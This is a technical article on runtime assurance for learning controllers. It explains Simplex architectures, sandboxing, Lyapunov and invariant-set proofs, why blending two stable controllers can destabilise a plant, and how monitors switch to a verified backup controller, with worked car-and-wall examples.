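# Separating learning components from the stability-critical parts of an adaptive system

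## Why the part that learns is kept apart

Control engineering deals with systems that regulate a machine or process, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude or a thermostat that holds a temperature. Some of these systems now include a component that learns, often a neural network, and engineers can seldom prove that it will behave well in every situation. One response is to keep the learning component but use a simpler part, which does not learn, to keep the system stable. A boundary between the two limits how the learning component can affect the rest of the system. This practice has several names, including runtime assurance, shielding, safety filtering and sandboxing. Most of what engineers know about it comes from aircraft, robots and industrial plants.

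### A car, a wall and a learner

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), uses the example of a car driving straight at a wall, which is simple enough to work through completely. The car is the plant, the control engineer's term for any physical or computing system under control. Its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. A controller reads the state and issues a command to accelerate or brake by some amount. The command changes the state, and the controller reads the new state and issues another command. This loop, called feedback, repeats many times a second.

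Now suppose the controller is a program that is still learning to drive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Its policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each state. If the reward is higher the sooner the car stops just short of the wall, and very low if the car touches it, a good policy brakes late and hard. To find out how late, the program has to brake later than it ever has before and observe the result. Exploration means trying actions with unknown results, as the program does here, because the known actions may not be the best.

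A wrong guess can make a crash unavoidable before it happens. A car that can slow down by *a* metres per second every second needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop from speed *v*. If *a* is 8, a car doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres, and a car doing 21 needs about 27.6. So a car doing 21 with 25 metres of clear road between it and a wall will hit the wall even with the brakes full on, arriving about 1.8 seconds later at 6.4 metres per second. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour, which would need a deceleration of roughly 167 times gravity to stop in time.

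They scale the maximum braking to 1. The wall is at position 0, the car is at position *x*₁ (negative until it arrives), and *x*₂ is its velocity towards the wall. An approaching car can still stop in time if and only if *x*₂² ≤ −2*x*₁. These states, together with those in which the car is standing still or backing away short of the wall, form a safe set, because full braking or reversing from any of them keeps the car off the wall for ever. From any other state short of the wall, a collision is inevitable.

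That last region makes trial and error awkward here because the penalty comes later than the mistake. When the learner passes the last point at which it could brake in time, its reward doesn't change until it hits the wall. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road the learner has to crash to get the information.

Updating brings a separate difficulty, because each update puts a different controller in charge of the car. Suppose engineers ran ten thousand approaches yesterday without a collision, and the network updated overnight. The update changed weights that the network uses in many states at once, so it may now brake differently even in situations unrelated to the experience behind the update, and engineers can't rely on yesterday's tests. Testing cannot keep up with nightly updates where the safety standard is high. In commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, a failure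 counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for some 114,000 years to log that many hours, and would have to start again after each update.

Inspecting the network does not help much either. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, an engineer can trace each low-level requirement in an ordinary design up to the aircraft-level requirement it serves. But nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights, which perform basic arithmetic, to any such requirement.

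### Learner, trusted core and boundary

According to Hobbs and colleagues, researchers in safe reinforcement learning generally address this either by changing what the learner optimises, so that it prefers less risky behaviour, or by putting a protective mechanism around it during training. A heavier penalty for touching the wall is an example of the first approach. It has an obvious weakness on a real road, because the learner still has to discover where the penalty lies. The second approach is the subject here.

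Separating the learning components divides the system into a learner, a trusted core and a boundary. The learner's behaviour comes from training and may keep changing. The trusted core contains the components that do not learn and that the system's guarantees depend on. The boundary is the rule or mechanism that limits how the learner can affect the plant and the trusted core. For a car with a learned driver, one rule is enough: the learner drives as long as its next command leaves the car able to stop in time under full braking, and otherwise the car brakes fully. The learner can then explore late braking, because the rule applies the brakes before it is too late to stop.

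An engineer can prove that this rule works using the strength of the brakes and the equations of the car's motion. The proof does not involve the learner, so it still holds if engineers retrain the learner, replace it or make it a thousand times larger. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main attractions of the approach. The proof is also easier than one about the whole controller, because it does not have to cover how well the car does its job.

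The rule's safety guarantee doesn't depend on the learner, so it doesn't ensure that the learner is useful. A learner that always holds the accelerator down would be safe behind the rule but worthless. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a mechanism should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller and cannot replace it. The rule also depends on the model being right. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared instead of 8, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres, so a boundary computed for dry asphalt would trigger braking too late.

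Three terms describe what a trusted core protects. A system is stable if it returns to, or stays near, its intended operating point after a disturbance. It is safe if its state never enters a forbidden region. A component is verifiable if engineers can establish, by proof or by exhaustive checking, that it meets a stated requirement. A system can be stable without being safe. For example, a cruise control that returns a car to 70 km/h after every gust of wind is stable, but it is unsafe if it holds that speed as the car approaches a wall.

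Engineers now propose the same division for much larger learning components. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) discuss vehicles and drones that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's language and vision systems. They advise against trying to make the model the trusted core. In their scheme, a monitor watches the learning controller at run time, and a verified controller can take over. The paper is a research agenda, so it is evidence of the field's direction but not of how well the scheme works at that scale.

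### What the boundary can restrict

The rule for the car restricts commands, so the plant may receive a different command from the one the learner proposes. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general form as a function that takes the current state and the desired command and returns the actual command, which should be safe and, subject to that, as close as possible to the desired one. Some designs switch to a backup controller, and others change the command only as much as safety requires.

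A boundary can instead restrict which controllers training can produce. Suppose the car begins to brake fully at some multiple of the distance it needs to stop, and training can adjust only that multiple. If the training software rejects any value below 1, every controller that training can produce stops in time, and nobody has to check commands one by one. This is harder for a network with thousands of weights, because someone has to describe the acceptable settings mathematically, and the description has to include controllers that perform well.

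Both of these restrictions depend on the trusted software running as written. But the learner is also software, and it often runs on the same computer as the monitor. If it overwrites the monitor's memory, uses up the processor's time or deletes a file that the monitor needs, the braking rule may never run. So a boundary may also have to restrict the memory, processor time, devices and files that the learner can use. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture for Improved Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) points out that existing protections inside the application program, even formally proven ones, leave the system exposed to errors in the operating system, in the software layers between it and the application, and in the processor.

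In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this concern with a system that runs two virtual machines on a single chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, keeps them apart. One machine runs Linux and the neural networks. The other runs the monitor and the backup controller, and it alone handles safety-critical sensing and actuation. Each has its own memory and its own processors or devices, and the hypervisor also limits how much one can slow the other down through the caches and memory they share.

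They give two practical and persuasive reasons for keeping the neural network apart. Neural-network software relies on large bodies of code and many third-party libraries, any of which an attacker might exploit. Graphics processors run networks fast on average, but the delay before each output varies widely, and in a physical system that moves quickly, a late command can be as bad as a wrong one. They tested the design on a small rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm has to keep upright. One benefit they list is that a neural controller could be trained directly on the physical machine.

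Isolation of this kind doesn't prevent harmful commands. A learner confined to its own memory and processor can still send an order for full acceleration into a wall, on time and in the correct format. Even a flawless check on commands fails if the learner can stop it from running, so a design that has to withstand both harmful commands and interference with the check needs both the check and the isolation.

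### Simplex and the sandbox

The idea has two origins, neither closely related to machine learning. One is the Simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute described in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) begin *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* with factories where people were afraid to improve the software. In one anecdote, a research department finds a better way to run a process and demonstrates it in a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install it. The technician who wrote the control program has left, and the last attempt to change the code brought the whole process down and cost thousands of dollars.

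The standard protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output. This did not help with upgrades, a problem Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If only a minority of the computers get the new version, the others outvote it however good it is, but if a majority get it, a bug in it takes over the system. Simplex pairs a new, possibly faulty controller with an older, dependable one, and leaves the new one in charge only while the plant's behaviour stays within set limits.

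The designers restricted resources as well as commands. A trusted "safety unit" can handle all of the new program's communication with the rest of the system, including its access to devices. The new program normally runs in its own region of memory, and the system either counts the processor time it uses or gives the safety unit higher priority. To demonstrate the method, Sha and colleagues invited audience members to rewrite the software while it was balancing an inverted pendulum, and to add any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. They give no measurements, and a laboratory pendulum tolerates errors well, but the audience's code was a reasonable substitute for an unverified component. Three years later, Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the method to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing (*The simplex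 architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

People who work on learning controllers probably took up this approach because a learner is, in effect, continually being upgraded. Nesti and colleagues trace the approach's use from testing new controllers, to security, and then to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

The idea's other source is the sandbox in computer security. The glossary entry *Sandbox*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a system that lets an untrusted application run in a highly controlled environment with only essential permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. An early use of the word is in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993), which addressed problems caused by add-on modules. For example, the desktop publishing program Quark XPress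 accepted extensions from other companies, and a faulty extension could corrupt the program's data.

Wahbe and colleagues give each distrusted module its own region of memory, where every address begins with the same pattern of bits. Before the module writes or jumps to an address that could not be checked in advance, two extra instructions overwrite the address's leading bits with that pattern. A bad address thus becomes one inside the module's own region, which keeps the error from affecting other modules but does not detect it. Separate trusted code decides whether to allow requests that involve files or other system resources. On their benchmark programs, the extra instructions increased running time by about 4 per cent.

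Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, explicitly borrow the idea of sandboxing, but they apply it during normal operation rather than testing, and use it to protect a physical plant rather than data. Their architecture, Safe-visor, checks every command from an unverified controller against a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. By their account, both controllers in Simplex are built to do the task, whereas in Safe-visor only the unverified controller pursues the task and the fallback just keeps the plant safe.

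The analogy with software sandboxes is limited because a trusted core for a physical plant must be able to control the plant as well as block commands. When a sandbox refuses a program's request to open a file, the program can stop there, usually without harm. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving after a monitor blocks a command, so a good replacement command has to be issued immediately.

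### Frozen learners and learners that keep learning

The car in the example learned while it drove, but many learning systems in engineering stop learning before they are used. Engineers train a network, usually in simulation, then freeze its weights and install it. After that, the network is a fixed function, like a hand-written controller.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI does not change during operation, so a manufacturer can assess it once, before use. It may collect data in service to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often it can be updated. Learning AI changes while it operates, so it is impossible to qualify each version, and the assurance has to address the learning itself. The FAA regards such systems as a research topic, warns that they may adapt in ways that weaken their original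 safety, and suggests that they may need new rules, such as active monitoring or repeated certification. European regulators are also at an early stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) first extended its proposed AI guidance to reinforcement learning in the draft it released for consultation in the summer of 2026.

The FAA names two options for a system that keeps learning, either to build the assurance into the operating environment or to make it part of the learning process. The first corresponds fairly closely to limiting the system's commands, and the second to limiting which controllers it can learn.

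Much of the published evidence concerns frozen learners, and only some of it applies to learners that keep changing. A proof about a particular network no longer applies once the weights change. Neither does a measurement of how often the monitor had to step in, because an updated learner may reach the boundary more or less often. The proof of the car's braking rule does not depend on the learner, so it holds even for one that changes every second, as long as the learner cannot change the rule.

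## Stability, safety, and how two stable controllers can make an unstable system

Engineers usually prove stability with a Lyapunov function and safety with an invariant set. The two proofs are related, but neither can replace the other. A system built from stable controllers can still be unstable, depending on how the designer combines them.

### A quantity that always falls

Hobbs and colleagues work through a system whose state is again a position *x*₁ and a velocity *x*₂. The controller commands an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂. With a prime for the rate of change, the equations of motion are

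*x*₁′ = *x*₂ and *x*₂′ = −*x*₁ − *x*₂.

A weight on a spring with a damper moves in the same way. The spring pulls the weight back towards position 0, and the damper resists its motion. The operating point is (0, 0), where the weight is at rest.

A Lyapunov function lets an engineer prove that the weight settles there without solving the equations. It is a quantity that equals zero at the operating point, is positive everywhere else, and falls as long as the system is away from that point. Energy is a natural candidate. Here it is proportional to *x*₁² + *x*₂², which changes at the rate −2*x*₂². That rate is zero whenever the weight stands still for an instant at the end of a swing, so energy does not fall quite all the time. Hobbs and colleagues use a slightly skewed version instead:

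*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

The middle term is too small to outweigh the squares, so *V* is positive away from the operating point. By the chain rule,

*V*′ = (2.4*x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂)*x*₁′ + (0.2*x*₁ + 2.2*x*₂)*x*₂′.

Substituting the equations of motion gives *x*₁*x*₂ terms with coefficients 2.4, −0.2 and −2.2, which cancel. What remains is

*V*′ = −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the operating point. In fact *V* always falls at a rate of at least 16 per cent of its current value per unit of time, so it shrinks towards zero and the state goes with it.

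For a linear system like this one, engineers routinely find *V* by choosing how fast it should fall and solving a set of linear equations for its coefficients. Nonlinear systems have no such general method, and a neural network makes the search harder. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from the learned policy's value function, an estimate of its future performance, and trains a second network to correct it. The method certified policies on standard simulated benchmarks, but according to the paper, very few techniques exist for certifying learned policies.

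### A region the state cannot leave

Suppose that position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Every state in the resulting square is acceptable at that moment, but the square is not a safe set. At position 1 and velocity 0.5, for example, the weight is moving outwards and is about to cross the position limit.

An invariant set is a region that the system never leaves once it is inside. A safe set is an invariant set that contains no forbidden states. The Lyapunov function *V* already defines an invariant set, the states with *V* ≤ 1, because a system that starts there can never reach a state with *V* > 1 while *V* is falling.

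The states with *V* ≤ 1 form an ellipse, and we still need to check that it fits inside the square. For a given *x*₁, *V* is smallest when *x*₂ = −*x*₁/11, where it equals about 1.19*x*₁². So *V* ≤ 1 limits |*x*₁| to about 0.92. The same calculation for *x*₂ gives a minimum of about 1.09*x*₂² and limits |*x*₂| to about 0.96. Both limits are below 1, so the ellipse fits inside the square and is a safe set.

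The ellipse does not contain every safe state. A weight released from rest at position 0.95, where *V* is about 1.08, starts outside the ellipse but stays within the limits forever. A monitor that allowed only states in the ellipse would therefore sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The actuator in this example can deliver an acceleration of at most 1, but at some points in the ellipse the controller commands about 1.27. If these commands are capped at 1, *V* falls more slowly but still falls, so the ellipse remains safe. Showing this takes a separate calculation, and the result could be different in another system.

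However, proving safety does not require a Lyapunov function. Under mild mathematical conditions, a region is invariant if the motion at every point on its boundary is directed inwards or along the boundary, regardless of the motion inside. A safety proof is therefore less demanding than a stability proof, in which *V* has to fall throughout the region.

### Safe but unstable, stable but unsafe

A car whose steering makes it weave stays in the middle of the lane if it starts exactly there, but the slightest gust sets off a swing that grows to half a metre on either side and continues forever. If the lane is wide enough, the car is safe, but it is not stable, because it neither returns to the middle nor stays as close to it as the gust left it. The equations *x*₁′ = *x*₂ and *x*₂′ = −*x*₁ + (0.25 − *x*₁² − *x*₂²)*x*₂ behave this way. Every small disturbance grows towards a circle of radius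 0.5, and the disc inside that circle is invariant.

The spring equations provide the opposite case. Suppose a car uses that control law to stop 10 centimetres from a wall, starting from rest one metre short of its stopping point. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the law would carry the car about 16 centimetres past the stopping point, so the car hits the wall. *V* falls throughout, including at the moment of impact. The stability proof is correct, but it doesn't account for the wall.

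Hobbs and colleagues remark that stability is a stronger condition than invariance, because any region in which a controller is stable is also invariant. This case shows that such a region can still contain forbidden states. The car never leaves the ellipse of constant *V* through its starting point, but that ellipse extends beyond the wall.

A designer who wants both stability and safety therefore has to prove both. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses a Lyapunov function to prove stability and a barrier function, which marks off an invariant region, to prove safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) defines a single region that meets both requirements. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back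 to its operating point. A safe region of attraction includes only the states from which the system also stays within its limits on the way back. The paper's delivery robot, for example, must stay within a metre of its path.

### How two stable controllers can fail together

A simple way to add a learner to a system that already has a stable controller is to average their commands or switch between them. Either method can make the system unstable, even if the learner and the controller are each stable on their own.

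Two stable controllers can make an unstable system, as a small example shows. Let the state be a pair of numbers (*x*₁, *x*₂), and let the next state equal the command. A red controller commands (4*x*₂, 0) and a blue controller commands (0, 4*x*₁). Used alone, each brings any state to zero in two steps. From (3, 5), for example, the red controller moves the state to (20, 0) and then (0, 0), while the blue one moves it to (0, 12) and then (0, 0).

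The average of their commands is (2*x*₂, 2*x*₁). It swaps the two coordinates and doubles them, so the state's length doubles at every step.

Alternating between the two controllers is worse because the state keeps growing. Starting from (0, 1), the red controller moves the state to (4, 0), the blue one moves it to (0, 16), and the red one then moves it to (64, 0). Each controller sets one coordinate to zero but leaves a large number in the other, which the next controller multiplies by four.

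Reducing one controller's share of the command makes the system stable only if that share is very small. If the red controller has a share λ and the blue one has the rest, two steps multiply the state by 16λ(1 − λ). This factor exceeds 1, making the system unstable, for every λ between about 0.07 and 0.93. Even giving an untried controller 10 per cent of the command would leave the system unstable.

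Lyapunov functions explain the failure. The function *x*₁² + 20*x*₂² falls at every step under the red controller, and 20*x*₁² + *x*₂² falls at every step under the blue one. But when the blue controller moves the state from (1, 0) to (0, 4), the red controller's function rises from 1 to 320. If one function fell under both controllers, they could take turns in any order without making the system unstable. In this system, they could also share the command if that function were convex, or bowl-shaped, because a convex function's value at the average of two points is never more than the average of its values at those points.

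Averaging two controllers can also make a system unsafe. Suppose one controller steers a car to the left of a post and another steers it to the right. Either is safe alone, but their average steers the car into the post. Jäger and colleagues warn about such cancellation in designs that shift control gradually from a learner to a trusted controller. They add that a blend can create resting points that neither controller has, and that such designs are hard to certify.

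### How general the problem is

The red and blue controllers are a contrived pair, but *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs are easy to find. Its Theorem 1 concerns linear systems, in which the next state is *Ax* + *Bu* for state *x*, command *u* and fixed matrices *A* and *B*. A linear controller sets *u* = −*Kx*, so each step multiplies the state by *A* − *BK*. The controller is stabilising if the spectral radius of that matrix, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

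The theorem assumes that the state has more than one coordinate and that *B* is square and of full rank, so the actuators can push every coordinate independently. For any linear controller *K*₁ for which *A* − *BK*₁ is not zero, and any share λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a stabilising controller *K*₂ for which the mixture λ*K*₂ + (1 − λ)*K*₁ gives a closed loop with a spectral radius above 1.

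As printed, the theorem needs one more exception. If *K*₁ is stabilising and *A* − *BK*₁ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so that it shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, then every mixture with another stabilising controller is stable. A lemma in the proof excludes this case. The correction barely weakens the result, because few controllers have this form.

The main step of the proof resembles the red and blue example. The off-diagonal entries of a triangular matrix do not affect its eigenvalues, so *K*₂ can be stabilising and still make one coordinate affect another enormously. The mixture combines that effect with one from *K*₁ in the opposite direction, which creates a loop that magnifies the state on each pass.

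The theorem establishes that a harmful partner exists, but not how often training would produce one. Its assumption about *B* also excludes many machines, including a car with one accelerator command and two state variables. Still, the designer of a boundary usually knows little about the learner's inner workings, and the theorem shows that testing the learner on its own would not be enough, because even a learner that passed with a perfect score could destabilise the plant when it shared the controls.

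### Switching slowly, or with a shared structure

Alternation fails in the example because the switches come too quickly. If each controller ran for two steps, the state would reach zero before the first switch. The minimum time between switches is called the dwell time. Hespanha and Morse showed in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that this minimum need only hold on average. A system that switches among stable linear systems is stable if the number of switches in an interval grows slowly enough with the interval's length, even if a few switches come close together.

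The disadvantage is that a bad controller keeps running until the next switch is allowed. Hespanha and colleagues (2003) warn that performance may deteriorate to an unacceptable level before then. A learner near a wall could hit it in that time.

Hespanha and Morse (2002), in *Switching between stabilizing controllers*, found a way to avoid waiting between switches when the plant and the controllers are linear. Many controllers have an internal memory, and engineers can program the same controller in several ways that behave identically when it runs alone. These versions have different memory contents at the moment of a switch, which changes the jolt that follows. According to Li and colleagues, choosing suitable versions keeps the system exponentially stable under switching. The method relies on a single mathematical description of all the linear controllers that stabilise a plant. Some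 designs that restrict what a learner can become also use this description.

The 2002 result does not conflict with Theorem 1, because Hespanha and Morse can choose how to implement every controller, whereas Li and colleagues combine the commands of existing controllers without changing them. The 2002 result does not cover neural networks, because they are nonlinear and nobody has a suitable description of them.

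### Letting trust only fall

Li and colleagues developed their own remedy for a frozen network treated as a black box. They assume that the plant is mostly linear, with an unknown nonlinear remainder, and use a standard linear controller as the base. The command at step *t* is λ*ₜ* times the learner's command plus (1 − λ*ₜ*) times the base controller's. The trust coefficient λ*ₜ* starts at 1. At each later step it falls by at least a fixed amount, and by more if the learner appears to be doing badly in recent data. It never rises, and it stops falling early only if the state reaches the operating point exactly. If the fixed amount is 0.05, the learner has no influence after at most 20 steps.

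The resulting system is exponentially stable if the remainder is small enough:

*C*ℓ < (1 − ρ) / (*C*F(1 + ‖*K*‖)).

Here *C*ℓ limits how strongly the remainder responds to changes in the state and command. ρ is the factor by which the base controller shrinks the state at each step on the linear model, *C*F allows for temporary growth, and ‖*K*‖ measures how strongly the controller reacts. If ρ is 0.9, *C*F is 2 and ‖*K*‖ is 4, then *C*ℓ has to be below 0.01, so the linear model would have to be very accurate.

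The guarantee also allows large excursions in the state. The bound on the state contains a factor (μ/γ) raised to the power *t*₀, where γ is the factor by which the bound shrinks per step under the base controller, μ grows with the learner's error, and *t*₀ is the step at which the learner's influence ends or the state reaches zero. If μ were twice γ and *t*₀ were 20, this factor would be about a million. The actual excursion might be far smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a large one, so a plant whose state must stay within fixed limits would need a separate safety check.

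Li and colleagues first tested the method on CartPole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. They computed the base controller using twice the true masses of the cart and pole, to imitate a crude model, and combined it with each of four ready-made learned policies. Some of the learned policies performed better than the base controller when the pole started nearly upright. At larger starting angles, two of them became unstable, while the adaptive method still stabilised the pole.

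The other test used records from a real electric vehicle garage to simulate five charging stations. The learned policy trained on data from May to August 2019. During the pandemic that followed, more people worked from home, and the morning peak in arrivals flattened. The average total rewards were as follows.

| Test period | Learned policy alone | Adaptive combination |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 |
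| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 |
| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 |

The combination earned about 27 per cent more than the learned policy in 2021, but 7 per cent less in late 2019, when conditions still resembled the training data. These figures support having a simple fallback for when conditions change, and the loss in 2019 is a reasonable price for that protection. The test is weaker evidence about stability, because the theorem assumes that the unknown remainder vanishes at the operating point. A newly arrived car with an empty battery violates this assumption, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

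### Later methods

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) switches between a frozen learned policy and a fallback controller instead of mixing their commands. The switch depends on the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates future reward from each state. The learned policy acts if the critic's estimate exceeds the best value recorded so far by a set margin. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts the rest of the time.

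The proof works by counting the learner's turns. If the critic's estimate starts at −100, cannot exceed 0 and has to improve by at least 1 each time, the learner can qualify in that way at most 100 times. If the random chance starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent a step, it adds at most about 100 more turns on average. After the learner's last turn the fallback runs alone, so the system reaches its goal with at least the probability that the fallback guarantees. This requires the fallback to work from every state, including any state in which the learner leaves the system. Malaniya and colleagues also say that their method does not detect or prevent violations of limits on the state, so it offers stability but not safety.

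Both this method and the falling trust coefficient keep the system stable by making the learner's total influence finite. This suits tasks that end, such as swinging up a pendulum. In a plant that runs for years, the learner would eventually stop contributing unless someone reset the count, and each reset would allow a new excursion.

Another approach does not require knowing in advance which controller is stabilising. Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023), in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*, start with a pool of controllers, at least one of which must be stabilising. Their algorithm tries one at a time, compares the state with a bound that a stabilising controller would respect, and permanently removes any controller that exceeds it. This keeps the state finite, but the algorithm can identify a bad controller only after it has pushed the state past the bound. If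 each bad controller made the state ten times larger before being removed, three in a row would make it a thousand times larger. The bound on the extra control cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of bad controllers.

For some plants, a learner can keep adjusting a mixture of controllers indefinitely without endangering stability. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*, Zhu and Tan (2026) study traffic lights that use max-pressure control. The controller at each intersection scores the possible light settings by how much congestion they would relieve and picks the one with the highest score. Different versions of max-pressure control measure congestion by queue length or by travel time. A learned policy weights each version's scores, and can change the weights at every intersection and every decision.

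They prove that queues stay stable whatever weights the policy chooses, as long as its choices do not depend on future information and the lights have some spare capacity for the traffic. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which allows the partner to be any stabilising controller, because here every version must meet the same conditions and the policy mixes scores instead of commands. In experiments on a network of 45 intersections in Qinzhou, China, the learned mixture reduced average delay by 15.6 per cent compared with the queue-based version alone, and by about 7 per cent compared with the best fixed mixture. A separate rule limits each intersection to a list of compatible settings, so the learned weights can lengthen someone's wait but cannot give conflicting streams of traffic a green light at the same time.

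## Switching to a verified backup controller

A plant can become unstable when two controllers that are each stable alone share the command or take turns. The Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues devised for upgrading industrial software, also switches between two controllers, but it decides when to switch by checking whether the next command would take the plant's state out of a safe set. If the learner and the backup controller are badly matched, the state may still move erratically within the safe set, but it cannot leave the set.

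### One step of the loop

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, divide a Simplex system into three parts. The backup controller comes with a proof that it keeps the plant safe from every state in some set. The learner comes with no proof. The monitor decides which of them controls the plant, by repeating these steps many times a second:

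1. The learner reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the plant to predict the next state under that command.
3. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the learner's command goes to the plant. If not, the backup controller's command goes instead.

For the car approaching a wall, with its position *x*₁ (negative before the wall) and speed *x*₂ as before, the command is an acceleration between −1 and 1. The backup controller always commands −1, which is full braking. While the car is moving forward, the condition for stopping in time is that the quantity

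*h* = −2*x*₁ − *x*₂²

is zero or more. This *h* is twice the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after an emergency stop.

Suppose the car is at −8 with a speed of 3.9, so *h* is 16 − 15.21 = 0.79, and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The table gives the outcome of three possible commands.

| Command | Next position | Next speed | Next *h* | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
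| +1 (full acceleration) | −7.605 | 4.0 | −0.79 | reject |
| 0 (coasting) | −7.610 | 3.9 | 0.01 | accept |
| −1 (full braking) | −7.615 | 3.8 | 0.79 | accept |

If the learner proposes full acceleration, the car brakes fully instead, and *h* stays at 0.79. A step with acceleration *u* lowers *h* by 2(1 + *u*) times the distance covered, so only full braking leaves *h* unchanged.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) prove safety by induction for any plant that moves in discrete steps, in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They call a set of states recoverable if it is a safe set under the backup controller. Suppose the plant is in such a set. If the monitor accepts the learner's command, the next state is also in the set, because the monitor has just checked that. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller acts and keeps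 the plant in the set. So a plant that starts in the set always stays there.

As with the braking rule, the argument holds for any learner, even a random number generator. It does require that the plant start in the set, that the monitor's prediction be correct, and that the decision arrive in time. The plant must also stay in the set between steps. While the car is moving forward, *h* never rises during a step, so checking it at the end is enough. Other plants may need a separate argument or an extra margin.

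### Why checking for collisions is not enough

Miller and colleagues show that it is unsafe to simulate the learner for a second or so and switch to the backup controller only if the simulation ends in a collision, a design they describe as popular. In their counterexample, the learner moves the plant from state A to state B, which is permitted, but from B both controllers lead to a forbidden state. A monitor that checks one step ahead allows the move to B, after which the backup controller cannot keep the plant out of the forbidden state.

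The same thing happens to the car. Starting at −8 with a speed of 3.9, a learner that holds full acceleration hits the wall after about 1.7 seconds, so a one-second simulation ends before the collision. At that speed, the simulation would first predict a crash when the car was 4.4 from the wall, but the car needs 7.6 to stop. Simulating further ahead only raises the speed above which the method fails, which is about 2.4*T* for a look-ahead of *T* seconds.

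In simulations of vehicles following a leader, Miller and colleagues found that monitors of this kind commonly allowed safety violations. They used the correct test, which is based on a recoverable set, only in the simplest scenario, where they could work out the set by hand. Finding that set is the main difficulty for most plants.

### Computing the safe set or simulating the backup

Engineers compute the safe set for a region-based monitor in advance, so at run time the monitor only has to evaluate a formula such as *h*. For the weight on a spring, the safe set was the ellipse *V* ≤ 1, so *h* = 1 − *V*. In practice the backup controller takes over slightly early, when *h* falls to some small positive number ε, so the condition for switching is *h* ≤ ε. Hobbs and colleagues print it as *h* ≥ ε, which would run the backup controller deep inside the ellipse and the learner near its edge. The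 simulation-based condition that they print next needs a similar correction.

Switching early leaves a buffer, which is most useful if the backup controller can restore it. The spring's controller can, because *V* falls whenever that controller acts. Full braking only keeps the car's *h* constant, so if a gust of wind uses up part of the buffer, the brakes cannot restore that part during the stop.

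A simulation-based monitor can check a command without a formula for the whole safe set. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the state that the learner's command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated plant avoids every forbidden state and finishes in a smaller set that engineers already know to be safe. For the car, this smaller set can contain every state short of the wall in which the car is standing still or backing away. After a step of full acceleration, the simulated stop takes 4 seconds and ends 0.395 beyond the wall, so the monitor rejects the command. After a step of coasting, the stop ends 0.005 short of the wall, so the monitor accepts it. Both decisions match those in the table.

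The simulation has to be long enough for the car to finish the manoeuvre. If it covered only 3 seconds, a car going faster than 3 would still be moving at the end, and the monitor would reject any command leading to such a speed, however far away the wall was.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers often cannot compute a large safe set for a complex plant, but they can usually simulate one manoeuvre. A simulation-based monitor is also easier to adapt to a changing environment, because engineers only have to update the simulation. However, it needs extra computation at every step, and its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. Designers can balance the two methods, since a larger precomputed set allows a shorter simulation. For example, a weight at rest at 0.95 is outside the spring's ellipse, but a simulation would show that it soon enters the ellipse without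 breaking any limit.

The manoeuvre can end with the vehicle still moving. A fixed-wing aircraft can finish in a circle that it can fly indefinitely, and a spacecraft can finish in a safe orbit.

### Chattering and latching

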